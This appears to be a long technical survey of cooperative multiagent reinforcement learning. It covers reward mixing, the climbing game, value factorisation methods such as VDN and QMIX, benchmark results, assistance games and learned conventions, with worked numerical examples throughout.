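In *Balancing Individual Preferences and Shared Objectives in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Durugkar, Liebman and Stone (2020) gave each agent α times the team's reward plus (1 − α) times an individual reward. Some mixtures beat the team's reward alone (α = 1). However, the individual reward measured how closely the agent followed a policy it preferred, which the researchers inferred from examples of that policy. The individual reward did not represent a separate gain to the agent, so α is not a cooperation weight.

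In one task, four predators had to surround a prey on a 10-by-10 grid. The team received +1 for a capture and −1 if it failed within 100 steps, so the agents had little to learn from until they caught the prey. Three of the four preferred policies could already catch it. With the best values of α (0.15, 0.09, 0.19 and 0.35), the predators needed about 17.7 steps, less than half as many as with the strongest baseline. In the other task, each of four agents chose a note, and only 48 of the 20,736 combinations made a valid chord. The best mixture scored more than three times as high as the team's reward alone.

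The mixture cannot have raised the best possible team score, because agents trained on the team's reward could have used the same policies. It must have made good policies easier to learn. Durugkar and colleagues' theory does not predict this improvement. It covers only how large α must be for the team's best outcome to remain an equilibrium. For example, if an agent can gain 2 in individual reward by breaking away from that outcome, and doing so lowers the team's reward by 3, α must exceed 2/(2 + 3) = 0.4. The condition always holds when agents are trained on the team's reward alone (α = 1).

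The preferences probably helped by giving the agents frequent hints. But some mixtures beat the pure team reward even when the preferred policy was to move at random, so hints may not fully explain the improvement. Durugkar and colleagues do not explain why the results differ from the theory.

The exact values of α deserve little trust. The searches used only 34 trial runs for the predators and 29 for the chords, so the winning mixtures may have scored well partly by luck. The scale of an inferred reward is also arbitrary, so α = 0.09 does not mean that the team's goal counted for 9%. Every agent could see the full state, so the experiments do not support partial selfishness as a response to partial information.

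Potential-based shaping is a safer way to give hints. It adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to s′, where Φ rates how promising a state is and γ is the agent's discount factor for later rewards. Without discounting, a predator that moves closer to the prey and then back again gets no net reward from the shaping. Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues note in *Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* that such shaping provably leaves the equilibria unchanged, and they combine it with difference rewards. The designer still has to know enough about the task to choose Φ.

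#### Caring about a partner in a stag hunt

In a stag hunt, two players do well if both hunt the stag, but a player who hunts alone does badly. Either player can safely forage instead. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, trained agents on (1 − α) × own reward + α × the partner's reward, which makes k = α/(1 − α). They compared self-interested agents (α = 0) with fully cooperative ones (α = 1/2).

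Each player gets 2 if both hunt and 1 for foraging. Suppose a lone hunter gets −2. A self-interested agent should then hunt only if it thinks its partner will hunt with probability above 3/4. For a fully cooperative agent (k = 1), the threshold falls to 3/8, because it also cares about not leaving its partner to hunt alone. If both agents start out thinking the other is equally likely to hunt or forage, self-interested agents settle on foraging and fully cooperative ones on hunting.

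Hunting together was already the best outcome and an equilibrium at k = 0. Learning agents reached this outcome more easily under full cooperation. In the two-player game, making only one agent cooperative worked almost as well as making both cooperative.

The benefit shrank in some larger groups. With five agents in a star-shaped network, a cooperative agent at the centre greatly improved the chance that everyone would hunt. When all five were connected to each other, a single cooperative agent had little influence. In a project whose success depended on whoever made the least effort, coordination stayed poor even when all five were cooperative. Peysakhovich and Lerer warn that a cooperative agent can be exploited in a social dilemma, and that counting others' rewards makes the training signal noisier. Difference rewards can reduce that noise.

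#### Teams with varied preferences

*Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (McKee, Gemp and colleagues, 2020) gives agents a target for how rewards should be divided. The target is an angle whose tangent is the others' average reward divided by the agent's own. At 45° the two rewards are equal, and at 90° the others get everything. Each agent receives its own reward minus a penalty for missing its target angle.

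These angles do not convert to k. Doubling everyone's reward leaves the angle unchanged, so a 45° agent cares about equality but values a gain to the whole group only through its own share. Even a 90° agent is not selfless, since it still receives its own reward.

The agents played two games in groups of five drawn from populations of 30. In HarvestPatch, apples stop growing in a patch if the players pick them all. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clean a river. An equality score of 1 means everyone earned the same.

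| Population | HarvestPatch: total reward | HarvestPatch: equality | Cleanup: total reward | Cleanup: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All at 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Varied, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Varied, average 75° | 1168 | 0.76 | 1939 | 0.87 |
| All at 90° | 1553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |

McKee and colleagues conclude that varied populations learn more general policies. In the 90° populations, most agents did the work while a few collected the apples. But no population had every agent at 75°, so the high Cleanup score could come from the average angle instead of the variety. At an average of 45°, where a direct comparison is possible, variety made little difference to the totals. Among the varied populations, a wider spread of angles was linked to a higher median reward only in HarvestPatch when the average angle was high.

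The preferences changed the agents' incentives, since self-interested agents gain by picking the last apple or leaving others to clean the river, but they did not change the highest total reward the agents could earn. Variety in preferences may also have made it easier for agents to divide the work. If team welfare is the sum of rewards, the uniform 90° population did best in HarvestPatch. A designer who finds that population's inequality unacceptable should include equality in the team's goal before choosing a training reward.

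#### Uncertain preferences during training

In *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, Baker (2020) trained agents with mixed rewards but tested them with each agent keeping all of its own reward (k = 0). In each training episode, agents shared random fractions of their rewards and received noisy information about who shared with whom, so each agent had to watch how the others behaved.

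Baker first tried a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays each player 2 per round, mutual defection pays 0, and a lone defector gets 4. Agents trained on their own rewards always defected, while those trained with random reward sharing learned to cooperate with each other and to defect more often against a partner that always defected. This reciprocity never appeared when teammates shared rewards equally and knew it for certain.

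As in the exchange of favours, reciprocity can be an equilibrium at k = 0, because defecting gains 2 now but loses an expected 18 over an average of nine further rounds. Random sharing helped the agents find this equilibrium without changing the rewards in the test.

Baker's results in a survival game were more limited. There was enough food for two of three agents, and in some runs one agent suffered up to 90% of the deaths, which suggests that the other two had formed a team. They still did worse than agents trained in fixed teams, and 1,000 training iterations took about 3.8 million episodes. Because the team formed by excluding the third agent, a designer responsible for all three should count that agent's losses too.

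### Learned weights and newer forms of credit

Several projects from 2026 learn parts of the reward that earlier designers set by hand. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Coordinated Preference for Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give each agent its own learned weights on the team's objectives. At a junction, for example, one traffic signal might focus on keeping queues short and another on keeping vehicles moving. They prove that, under suitable conditions, even small differences between the agents' weights improve the team's objective, and they report better results in several test environments and a traffic-control problem. These weights divide up the team's goals and do not determine how much one agent cares about another, so they can differ even when every agent works fully for the team.

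Other work adapts the counterfactual comparison. When actions vary continuously, a critic may be trained on too few examples of the default action to estimate its value accurately. *A Self-Evolving Default Action for Cooperative Tasks with Continuous Action Space* (2026) lets the default change during training to help the critic get enough examples for a reliable estimate. A doctoral project by Thakar extends difference rewards to teams with several objectives and infrequent feedback.

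The methods of Peysakhovich and Lerer, McKee and colleagues, and Baker all use other agents' rewards in training, which agents with different owners may not have access to. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) studies cooperation between agents that cannot observe each other's rewards.

### A procedure for choosing the training reward

1. Fix the test score first. Use team welfare, in the agents' original utilities, for every training method.
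2. Train a first version on the team's reward. If it learns too slowly, hold the other agents' policies fixed, change one agent's action in many recorded situations, and compare the effect on the team's reward with its ordinary variation.
3. If the effect is lost in the noise, use a difference reward when a simulator is available and a counterfactual critic when it isn't. Calculate the reward centrally during training if agents cannot see enough to do it themselves.
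4. Check how often the new reward and the team's reward move in the same direction when one agent changes its action. Include situations with hidden colleagues and actions whose effects come later. Agogino and Tumer found that plotting alignment and learnability let them select a good reward about 100 times faster in their more difficult environment.
5. If the agents learn reliably but settle on a poor outcome, try potential-based hints, different starting policies or a temporary mixture of rewards. Then remove the mixture and continue training on the team's reward. If welfare stays high, the mixture was probably needed only for learning. If it falls, the agents may have depended on the changed incentives, or the noise may have pushed them off a good policy, so repeat the test with a difference reward.
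6. Give every method the same total training budget, including the runs spent searching for weights. Retrain the winner from new random starts before comparing its welfare with that of the pure team reward.

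## Train policies that act on local observations

When a team's problem is too large to search, or nobody can write down its probabilities, the designer can train the agents' policies by reinforcement learning, usually in a simulator, with the team's reward or a difference reward. Training can handle larger teams than exact planning can, but it usually doesn't guarantee the best joint plan.

### Independent learners

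Many training methods build on Q-learning. In its simplest form, an agent keeps an estimate Q(a) of the reward that each action a brings. After it takes action a and receives reward r, it changes the estimate to

Q(a) + η × (r − Q(a))

where η is a learning rate between 0 and 1. If the estimate is 5 and η is 0.1, a reward of −30 lowers it to 1.5. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate and sometimes explores another. In a task with several steps, it keeps separate estimates for each situation and counts what it expects to earn later. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table of estimates with a neural network.

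In independent learning, each agent runs its own Q-learner and treats the other agents as part of the environment. It needs only its local observations and the reward. But the other agents are learning too, so an estimate that was right earlier in training can become wrong. The usual proof that Q-learning finds the correct values doesn't apply here, because it assumes a fixed environment.

### The climbing game

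*The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) shows the difficulty in a game with nothing to observe. Two agents each choose one of three actions at the same time, and the team receives the payoff in the table.

| | Column agent: 1 | Column agent: 2 | Column agent: 3 | Row agent's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row agent: 1 | 11 | −30 | 0 | −6.3 |
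| Row agent: 2 | −30 | 7 | 6 | −5.7 |
| Row agent: 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1.7 |
| Column agent's average | −6.3 | −7.7 | 3.7 | |

Early in training, both agents choose almost at random, so each learns the average payoff of each action. The agents get the best outcome, 11, when both choose action 1, but that action has the worst average for the row agent and the second worst for the column agent. Action 3 has the best average for both, so they settle on it and get 5.

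The row agent then discovers that action 2 earns 6 against a partner that plays action 3. After the row agent switches, the column agent discovers that action 2 earns 7. They stop there because either agent would lower the payoff by changing alone.

Even these two improvements happen only if the agents explore little. Suppose the column agent mostly plays 3 but tries each of its other actions with probability e. The row agent then averages 5 − 10e from action 3 and 6 − 35e from action 2, so it switches to action 2 only if e is below 4%. The column agent switches only if the row agent tries each alternative less than 2.7% of the time. But Claus and Boutilier point out that each switch takes longer as exploration fades.

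They prove that both agents will almost surely reach an equilibrium if the learning rate falls at a suitable pace, every agent keeps trying every action, and exploration gradually disappears. The theorem does not establish which equilibrium the agents reach, so it could be the pair worth 7.

As with the crate, changing the cooperation weight would not help. The row agent avoids action 1 because it expects its partner to choose badly, not because it gives too little weight to the team's objective.

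### How learners can reach the best pair

Claus and Boutilier also studied agents that see each other's actions and learn the payoff of every pair of actions. These agents did little better than independent learners in a simpler game. They judged each of their own actions by its average payoff against the partner's past choices, so knowing that a pair was worth 11 would not make them choose it.

An optimistic learner ignores any result that would lower an estimate. In the climbing game, it ends up valuing each action by the best payoff that action has produced. Both agents value action 1 highest, at 11, so they choose the best pair. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2020) reports that Lauer and Riedmiller proved in 2000 that such learners find the best joint plan if the environment is deterministic and only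 one joint action is best.

Random rewards can mislead optimists. Suppose the pair worth 5 instead gave a reward of 50 one time in ten and otherwise nothing. Its average reward would still be 5, but an optimist would value action 3 at 50 and never move to action 1.

Optimistic agents also have trouble when several pairs of actions are equally good. Claus and Boutilier tested this in a game where two different pairs earn 10, combining one action from each loses 10, and a safe pair earns 2. Purely optimistic agents did poorly. Agents that weighted each action's best payoff by the estimated chance that their partner would make the matching choice reached one of the best pairs every time. The experiments were preliminary, and the method requires agents to see what their partners do.

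Other learners are less extreme. Hysteretic learners lower their estimates more slowly than they raise them, and lenient learners ignore many bad results at first but fewer as training goes on. Rashid and colleagues note that neither kind distinguishes a partner's mistake from bad luck.

A central learner can avoid the problem by treating each pair of actions as one joint action, trying all nine, and keeping the best. But 20 agents with three actions each have about 3.5 billion joint actions, and a central learner that uses every agent's observations still needs those observations after training.

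### Central training and local use

A designer with a simulator can see the full state and every agent's actions, even if the agents cannot. Centralised training with decentralised execution uses this extra information during training, but the finished policies act only on local observations. COMA, the method with the counterfactual critic, works this way.

| Method | What training uses | What an agent uses afterwards |
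|---|---|---|
| Independent Q-learning | the agent's own history and reward | its own history |
| VDN | all agents' histories and actions | its own history |
| QMIX | all agents' histories and actions, and the full state | its own history |
| MAPPO | the agent's own history for its policy, everyone's information for the critic | its own history |
| IPPO | the agent's own history for both policy and critic | its own history |
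| Central joint learner | everyone's information | everyone's information |

The designer could instead train one central policy and have each agent imitate its part. Rashid and colleagues warn that the central policy relies on information that no single agent has. That is why the delivery team did better with rules designed for agents with separate information.

### Adding up values, or mixing them

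Value decomposition networks (VDN), which Sunehag and co-authors proposed in 2017, estimate the team's future reward as a sum:

Q_team = Q_1(h_1, a_1) + … + Q_n(h_n, a_n)

Here h_i is agent i's history and a_i its action. Training adjusts the individual values so that their sum predicts the team's reward as well as possible. Afterwards, each agent picks the action with the highest individual value. A sum is largest when every term is largest, so these separate choices maximise the estimated team reward. With 20 agents and ten actions each, finding the best joint action this way means comparing 200 values instead of 10^20.

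QMIX replaces the sum with a mixing network that satisfies

∂Q_team/∂Q_i ≥ 0 for every agent i

This condition is called monotonicity. If an agent switches to an action with a higher individual value, the team's estimate cannot fall, whatever the others do, so each agent can still choose its action alone. QMIX enforces the condition by keeping the mixing weights non-negative. A second network sets those weights from the full state, which is needed only during training.

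QMIX's mixing network can represent more payoffs than VDN's sum can. Suppose a computer earns 14 if one agent supplies the hardware and another ships it, and nothing otherwise. Neither agent can lower the payoff by helping, so QMIX can represent it exactly, but VDN can't. If all four cases are equally common in training, VDN's best fit is 10.5 when both help, 3.5 when one does and −3.5 when neither does. VDN still gives the highest value to both helping, so its agents act well here.

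Neither method can fully represent a payoff when an agent's best action depends on what another agent does at the same time, a limit that *QMIX* (2018) describes. In the crate example, lifting is the better action only if the other agent also lifts, but a monotonic mixture has to rank an agent's actions the same way whether or not the other agent lifts.

The climbing game has such a payoff. If training samples all nine pairs of actions equally, the best-fitting sum values the pair worth 11 at −9.2 and the pair worth 5 at 8.8. In *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Bhustali, Morato and colleagues (2026) trained several methods on the game 30 times each. VDN's best run settled on the pair worth 6 and valued the pair worth 11 at −8.95. QMIX reached 11 in only a few runs, and Bhustali and colleagues attribute those successes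 to coincidence.

More training does not remove this limit. *Weighted QMIX* (2020) shows that QMIX can choose the wrong joint action even if it tries every action in every state and minimises its error exactly. In one example, QMIX estimates the value of the best joint action as −12, but the true value is 8.

#### When one repair is enough

Bhustali and colleagues show that a similar mistake can arise in maintenance. Suppose two pumps have failed, each repair costs 1, and a system failure costs 10. If the system needs only one pump, the agents should repair just one, at a total cost of 1. But averaged over the partner's two choices, the total cost is 1.5 if an agent repairs its pump and 5.5 if it does nothing. VDN therefore has both agents repair, at a total cost of 2. Repairing both is correct if the system needs both pumps.

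The monotonic mixture that best fits the one-pump case has no such bias towards two repairs, but it gives the same value, −1.33, to all three outcomes with at least one repair, so the agents can't learn from it that a second repair is wasteful.

#### More expressive values

QTRAN learns an unrestricted estimate of the team's value and a simpler one that lets each agent choose its action alone. In principle, it can represent many more payoffs than QMIX. Rashid and colleagues explain that solving its equations exactly takes too much computation because they involve every joint action, and that the approximate version performed poorly on complex tasks.

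Another approach adds up a value for every pair of agents instead of every single agent. *Analysing Factorizations of Action-Value Networks for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) tested this on a larger climbing game, in which the best action yields a reward only if every agent chooses it. Only the pairwise method ranked the best joint action correctly. A network that learned all joint actions separately did not finish learning in the available time. A drawback of the pairwise method is that an agent's best action depends on its partners' choices, so the agents generally have to coordinate before they act.

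### Policies with and without a central critic

MAPPO and IPPO both use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which adjusts each agent's action probabilities directly. PPO makes an action more likely if it led to a better result than a critic predicted. It also limits how far one update can move the policy. With a typical limit of 20%, raising the probability of such an action from 0.5 to more than 0.6 in one update doesn't improve the training objective any further.

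Multi-agent PPO (MAPPO) uses a central critic with joint information, while independent PPO (IPPO) gives each agent a critic that uses only that agent's own history. With either method, the designer can discard the critics after training.

A central critic can evaluate a situation more accurately because it receives information the agent lacks. But the agent still has to act without that information, and the critic's input grows with the team. In the climbing game, the critic has no extra information to use, and Bhustali and colleagues found that MAPPO and IPPO performed similarly and missed the best payoff. A related method whose agents observe the full state but choose their actions separately always settled on a payoff of 7. Two central learners that chose both agents' actions jointly reached the best payoff, 11, every time.

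These results show that sharing information is not enough to escape the trap. When only one agent moves towards action 1, its partner usually plays something else, so training makes action 1 less likely again, however good the critic is.

### Memory and messages

An agent that cannot see something now may have seen evidence of it earlier. If each reading of a sensor is right 85% of the time, the majority of three independent readings is right about 94% of the time. A policy that uses only the latest reading loses this benefit. A recurrent neural network lets the policy use earlier readings by carrying a summary of past observations from one step to the next.

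*Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (2025) points out that in a team, this summary must also help the agent predict its partners. According to Mao and colleagues, for agents to lose nothing by forgetting the rest of their history, each must be able to update its summary from new observations and use it to predict future observations, rewards and the others' private information as well as it could from the full history.

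If the summary merges situations that call for different actions, a random choice can beat any fixed rule. Suppose a robot cannot tell the left end of a corridor from the right end, and the exit is in the middle. If it always moves right, it stays stuck at the right end, but if it picks a direction at random each time, it will eventually get out.

Memory can help agents coordinate without messages. Bhustali and colleagues studied a system that needs only one working component. In the best local policy they found, two agents each repaired their component every five steps, at different times. Neither agent could see a clock or the other's component. Each timed its repairs using only its uncertainty about its own component, which rose predictably after each repair.

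Memory can't give an agent information it never had any evidence of. Agents need messages to get that information, and they can learn what to send. The simplest way to teach them is to treat a message as another action and reward it based on the team's result. DIAL, a 2016 method that Rashid and colleagues describe, instead connects sender and receiver during training. The receiver's error passes back through the message, so the sender learns directly how a different message would have helped.

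Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, examined a task in which a speaker sees the goal and a listener has to move to it. The speaker can send only three numbers at a time. The speaker's past behaviour accounted for more than 15% of the listener's otherwise unpredictable behaviour, the highest share among three related tasks. In another of the three, each agent sees the other's goal and can send ten numbers. With the relevant information available at every step, the agents relied less on memory.

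Messages can help even when there is no hidden fact to report. If the row agent in the climbing game commits to action 1 and says so, the column agent's best reply is also 1. But the agents first have to learn what the message means, and a partner trained elsewhere may not understand it. The team also still needs the communication channel after training, unlike a team trained with QMIX.

### Recent benchmark results

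In 2020, Rashid and colleagues reported that QMIX beat independent Q-learning, VDN and COMA on battles in StarCraft II. Those scores are now mainly of historical interest, because Ellis and co-authors later found that agents could win many of the same battles while ignoring their observations (cited by Tessera and colleagues).

Bhustali and colleagues provide a stricter comparison because they also computed a nearly optimal central plan. Each of their four agents maintains one component that wears out, and can inspect it, repair it or do nothing. The system needs one, two, three or all four components to work, depending on the version tested. The table shows how much more each method's best policy cost than the central plan.

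| Method | Needs all four | Needs three | Needs two | Needs one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VDN | −0.1% | 1.8% | 7.5% | 15.4% |
| QMIX | 0.0% | 1.7% | 4.1% | 12.5% |
| MAPPO | 0.1% | 2.1% | 6.8% | 7.4% |
| IPPO | 0.2% | 2.2% | 5.3% | 8.6% |
| Best simple inspection rule | 22% | 18% | 15% | 39% |

The small negative figure is within sampling error. All four methods did well when every component mattered, and their losses grew when the agents had to decide which of them could safely do nothing. IPPO beat MAPPO in one setting and nearly matched it in the others.

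When one component is enough, agents that saw everything but chose separately still lost 6.8%, while the best method with local information, again one with a central critic, lost 6.3%. Missing information therefore does not explain most of the loss, and learning and coordinating separate choices seems to be the larger problem.

The table favours the learners somewhat, because it shows the best of ten training runs. MAPPO and IPPO also trained for 20 million steps, compared with 2.5 million for VDN and QMIX. The "independent" agents shared one network, with the agent's number as an extra input, so they could learn from each other's experience. Agents that must train in complete isolation may do worse.

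#### When central training does not help

*Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate* (Atif, Atif and colleagues, 2026) compared independent and central Q-learning in a game where two predators chase two prey. The central learners coordinated no more than the independent ones. The central learners learned values for joint actions, but each chose its own action by averaging over its partner's possible actions, much like the agents that knew every payoff in Claus and Boutilier's experiments.

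When both predators instead took the best joint action, they caught faster prey 42% sooner on a small grid with unlimited stamina. This had no benefit on a larger grid, where in most cases the predators had never tried the best joint action during training. On that grid, which method performed better depended on the rule for breaking ties between equally valued actions. The study is a preprint, and it does not show how the methods compare when the task requires teamwork, because one predator could catch prey alone.

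*Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026) covers agents whose interests partly conflict. Independent learners matched or beat centrally trained ones where agents benefited from lasting reciprocity, but central training did better where agents had to coordinate or control free riders. The paper hypothesizes that central training disrupts reciprocity, which independent learners discover gradually. The reciprocity result may not carry over to teams with one shared payoff.

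#### Tests that barely require partial observability

Tessera and colleagues trained MAPPO and IPPO, with and without memory, in 37 common test scenarios. Memory brought a statistically significant improvement in only 16 of them. It helped in all 12 StarCraft-like scenarios but in none of the 16 from Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game.

A scenario may require memory even if memory did not help the agents trained on it. In Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's hand except their own, memory made no significant difference. Tessera and colleagues attribute this to the learners' failure to use it. The test could also have missed small gains, since it had only ten training runs per setting.

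The other tests are easier to pass. An agent's private information helped to predict a colleague's action in 26 scenarios, but a scenario passed if the measured effect exceeded the average for shuffled data. Even with no real effect, a scenario would pass about half the time, so 26 is probably too high.

Another weakness is that agents tend to take a non-cooperative option whenever a task allows one (*Certifying cooperation*, 2026). The paper's task generator therefore labels each layout by the cooperation it requires, and can keep training and test layouts separate. Training also needs many layouts, as is well known from single-agent learning. In the video game CoinRun, agents trained on 16,000 levels still partly memorised them.

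A designer can apply these checks to their own task by training the team once with memory and once without, and then hiding one agent's observations from that agent. If the score barely changes, the task may not require the agents to handle partial information. The designer can then remove one agent to see whether the task requires a team.

### What training can guarantee

The convergence proofs for independent and optimistic learners cover only simple cases, and a central learner soon has too many joint actions to try.

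Rashid and colleagues warn that policy-gradient methods, which include MAPPO and IPPO, can get stuck in local optima. VDN and QMIX keep the agents' separate choices consistent with an estimate of the team's reward, but that estimate can be wrong. None of these methods is generally guaranteed to find the team's best plan when it uses neural networks.

The designer can look for a better plan by repeating the training from different starting points. The designer can also retrain two agents as if they were one while holding the rest of the team fixed, which in the climbing game finds the pair of actions worth 11. A team of 20 has 190 pairs of agents to try, and this search can still miss an improvement that requires three agents to change together.

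## Prepare agents for partners they do not know

So far, agents have mostly learned alongside the partners they later work with. An agent that meets a stranger does not know what the stranger wants or which of several equally good ways of working the stranger follows. Knowing the goal is not enough to predict the way of working. For example, two drivers who meet head-on both want to avoid a crash, but they can still swerve to the same side of the road.

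*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies how a robot can learn what a person wants. It leaves the separate problem of choosing among equally good pairs of policies to later work.

### Inferring what a partner wants

Their model is now called an assistance game. A human and a robot share one payoff, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state, both actions and a parameter θ that describes what the human wants. The human knows θ, and the robot knows only how likely each value is. The robot has no separate utility to weigh against the human's, so this is a team problem with private information about the payoff.

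Assistance games are easier to plan for than most Dec-POMDPs. Only θ is private, and it never changes, so the common-information method works well. With 100 states and 10 possible goals, the coordinator's problem has 1,000 hidden states however long the game lasts. The robot only needs to remember the current state and its probabilities for θ, not the history.

The robot updates those probabilities with Bayes' rule, multiplying the probability of each goal by how likely the human's action would be under that goal. Suppose a colleague needs either part A or part B, and the helper considers both equally likely. The colleague takes a step towards shelf A. Someone who needs A steps that way 80% of the time, and someone who needs B does so 20% of the time. The probability of A is now

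(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

A second step in the same direction raises it to 0.94.

### Asking, waiting or acting

Suppose the team gains 10 points if the agent fetches the right part, loses 20 if it fetches the wrong one, and gets 0 if it fetches nothing. If the colleague needs part A with probability p, fetching A gains 30p − 20 points on average. Watching for one more step loses 1 point because of the delay. Asking the colleague gets a reliable answer, but loses 2 points if the colleague is free and 8 if the question interrupts delicate work.

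| Probability of A | Fetch A now | Watch one more step, then decide | Ask a free colleague | Ask a busy colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −5 | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.80 | 4 | 4.6 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.94 | 8.2 | 7.2 | 8 | 2 |

At 0.50 or 0.80, the helper should ask a colleague who is free and watch one who is busy. At 0.94, it should fetch A whether the colleague is free or busy. These choices stay the same if the helper can keep watching for longer.

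*Value of Information* (2026) turns this comparison into a rule that the helper should ask if the expected value of acting after the answer exceeds the value of acting now plus the penalty for asking. An answer is worth 10 at even odds, because without it the helper does best to fetch nothing, but only 1.8 at a probability of 0.94. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) proposes that people ask for the same reason, when their best available action could turn out much worse than the one they would choose with full information.

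Asking is less worthwhile when mistakes are easy to correct. If the colleague can swap a wrong part at a total loss of 3, a wrong guess still leaves the team with 7. When both parts are equally likely to be right, fetching either one then averages 8.5, more than asking a free colleague. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) includes such corrections in its method, which uses a language model to propose what a user might mean and to simulate the user's answers. In household planning tasks, the method satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, against 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask questions, with roughly a fifth as many questions. The users in these tests were also simulated, so the result doesn't show how much real people mind being interrupted.

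### Partners who teach, and partners with their own aims

The 80% in the example is an assumption about how the colleague behaves. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) stresses that what a robot should conclude from an action depends on the human's whole policy. If the colleague knows the helper is watching and steps towards the right shelf 95% of the time, one step raises the probability to 0.95, and the helper can fetch the part at once.

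A person may accept a worse result now to teach the robot. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person makes two items, and then a robot makes either 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. The person values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. Making two staples is worth 1.02, but the robot would conclude only that the person prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person gives up 0.02 at first and gains 4.1 later. A robot that assumes people always do the best thing for the task at hand can therefore misread an experienced user.

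Not every partner shares the agent's goal or tries to teach it. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011) introduces interactive POMDPs, which assume neither. The agent assigns probabilities to combinations of a world state and a model of the other agent. A simple model might give every action the same probability. A richer one includes the other agent's preferences and beliefs, and the agent predicts that the other agent will choose the best action given both.

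The alternative is to treat the other agent as background noise. Suppose an agent listens for a tiger behind one of two doors and hears correctly 85% of the time. Two growls from the left make it 97% sure that the tiger is there. Now suppose another agent opens a door in one turn out of five, after which the tiger is placed behind either door at random. The same two growls then make the first agent only 95% sure. An ordinary POMDP keeps the one-in-five rate fixed, while an interactive POMDP lets the agent learn that this partner rarely opens a door.

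The richer model takes much more computation. The other agent may hold beliefs about the first agent's beliefs, and so on without end, so Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi limit the nesting to a fixed depth and accept approximate plans.

### Why a caring helper attracts exaggeration

Inference from behaviour fails if the partner gains by misleading the agent. Suppose a helper at k = 1 has an outside offer worth 6, and a job is worth 3 to the helper and 2 to a colleague. If the colleague reports 2, the helper values the job at 5 and takes the offer. If the colleague claims 4, the helper values the job at 7 and does it, so the colleague gains 2 and the helper loses 3.

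To get the help, the colleague must claim more than 3/k, which is 3 at k = 1 and 6 at k = 1/2. At k = 0, no claim is large enough. So the higher the weight, the smaller the lie needed. Suppose the colleague always claims 7, the most anyone would believe, and outside offers are equally likely to fall anywhere between 2 and 10. Compared with making the best choice each time, the team loses on average 1.56 per request at k = 1, 0.14 at k = 1/2 and 0.25 at k = 0.

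As before, the lower weight only makes up for a bad estimate, since a helper at k = 1 would lose nothing if it knew that this colleague's jobs were worth 2. The colleague's own weight also matters, because a colleague that counts the helper's utility at 2/3 or more has no reason to tell a lie that gains it 2 but makes the helper lose 3.

One remedy is to charge the colleague for what others lose by its request, as the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism does. With an outside offer of 6, the colleague would pay 3 for the help. It would then want the help only if its true gain exceeded 3, which is also when the team benefits, so it could not gain by lying. The designer needs a currency that everyone values equally, a way to collect payments and an honest figure for the outside offer. Paying the helper gives it a reason to overstate that offer, while paying into a central account takes the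 money out of the team.

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that watches several people work and then acts for all of them. The paper applies a theorem by Allan Gibbard to the case where the people care mostly about what the robot does later. If there are no payments and the robot follows a fixed rule that involves no chance, each person can have a best strategy whatever the others do only if the rule allows just two outcomes or lets one person decide.

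People have less reason to mislead the robot when their demonstrations are real work. Suppose someone values jobs X, Y and Z at 5, 4 and 0 per round, and expects the robot to choose Z for the group unless they demonstrate Y. They lose 1 per round by doing Y instead of X. If the robot will then work for three rounds, they gain 12 by getting it to do Y instead of Z, so they benefit from misleading it only if the demonstration lasts fewer than 12 rounds. In a follow-up paper, Fickinger, Critch and Zhuang (2020) prove that people's work reveals their preferences if they earn a large enough share of the total reward themselves. The drawback is that the group leaves less of the work to the robot.

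### The same goal but different conventions

Agents with identical and fully known objectives can still fail to coordinate. *Learning Conventions in Multiagent Stochastic Domains using Likelihood Estimates* (Boutilier, 1996) gives an example in which two agents each go left or right and earn 1 if they end up in the same place. Both going left and both going right are best joint plans. Unlike the learners in the climbing game, these agents know the best pairs of actions, but they still have to pick the same pair, and no value of k determines which.

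Boutilier lists three remedies: the agents can communicate, the designer can impose a convention such as driving on the right, or the agents can learn a convention by meeting repeatedly. To learn one, each agent counts its partner's past choices, starting with one imaginary left and one imaginary right, and makes the best reply to the more frequent choice. When the counts are even, it chooses at random. If both go left in the first round, they keep going left. If A goes left and B goes right, each expects the other to repeat its choice, so both switch and fail to match again. The counts are then even, so both choose at random again. On average, they fail to match in two rounds before they agree.

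Learning is harder if actions can fail and the agents see only where everyone ends up. If each agent lands on the wrong side 10% of the time, two agents who both choose left end up on different sides in 18% of rounds, and a run of these failures can make them abandon a convention that works. Boutilier therefore suggests that agents use evidence available to all of them to rule out the other plans, and then stop reconsidering.

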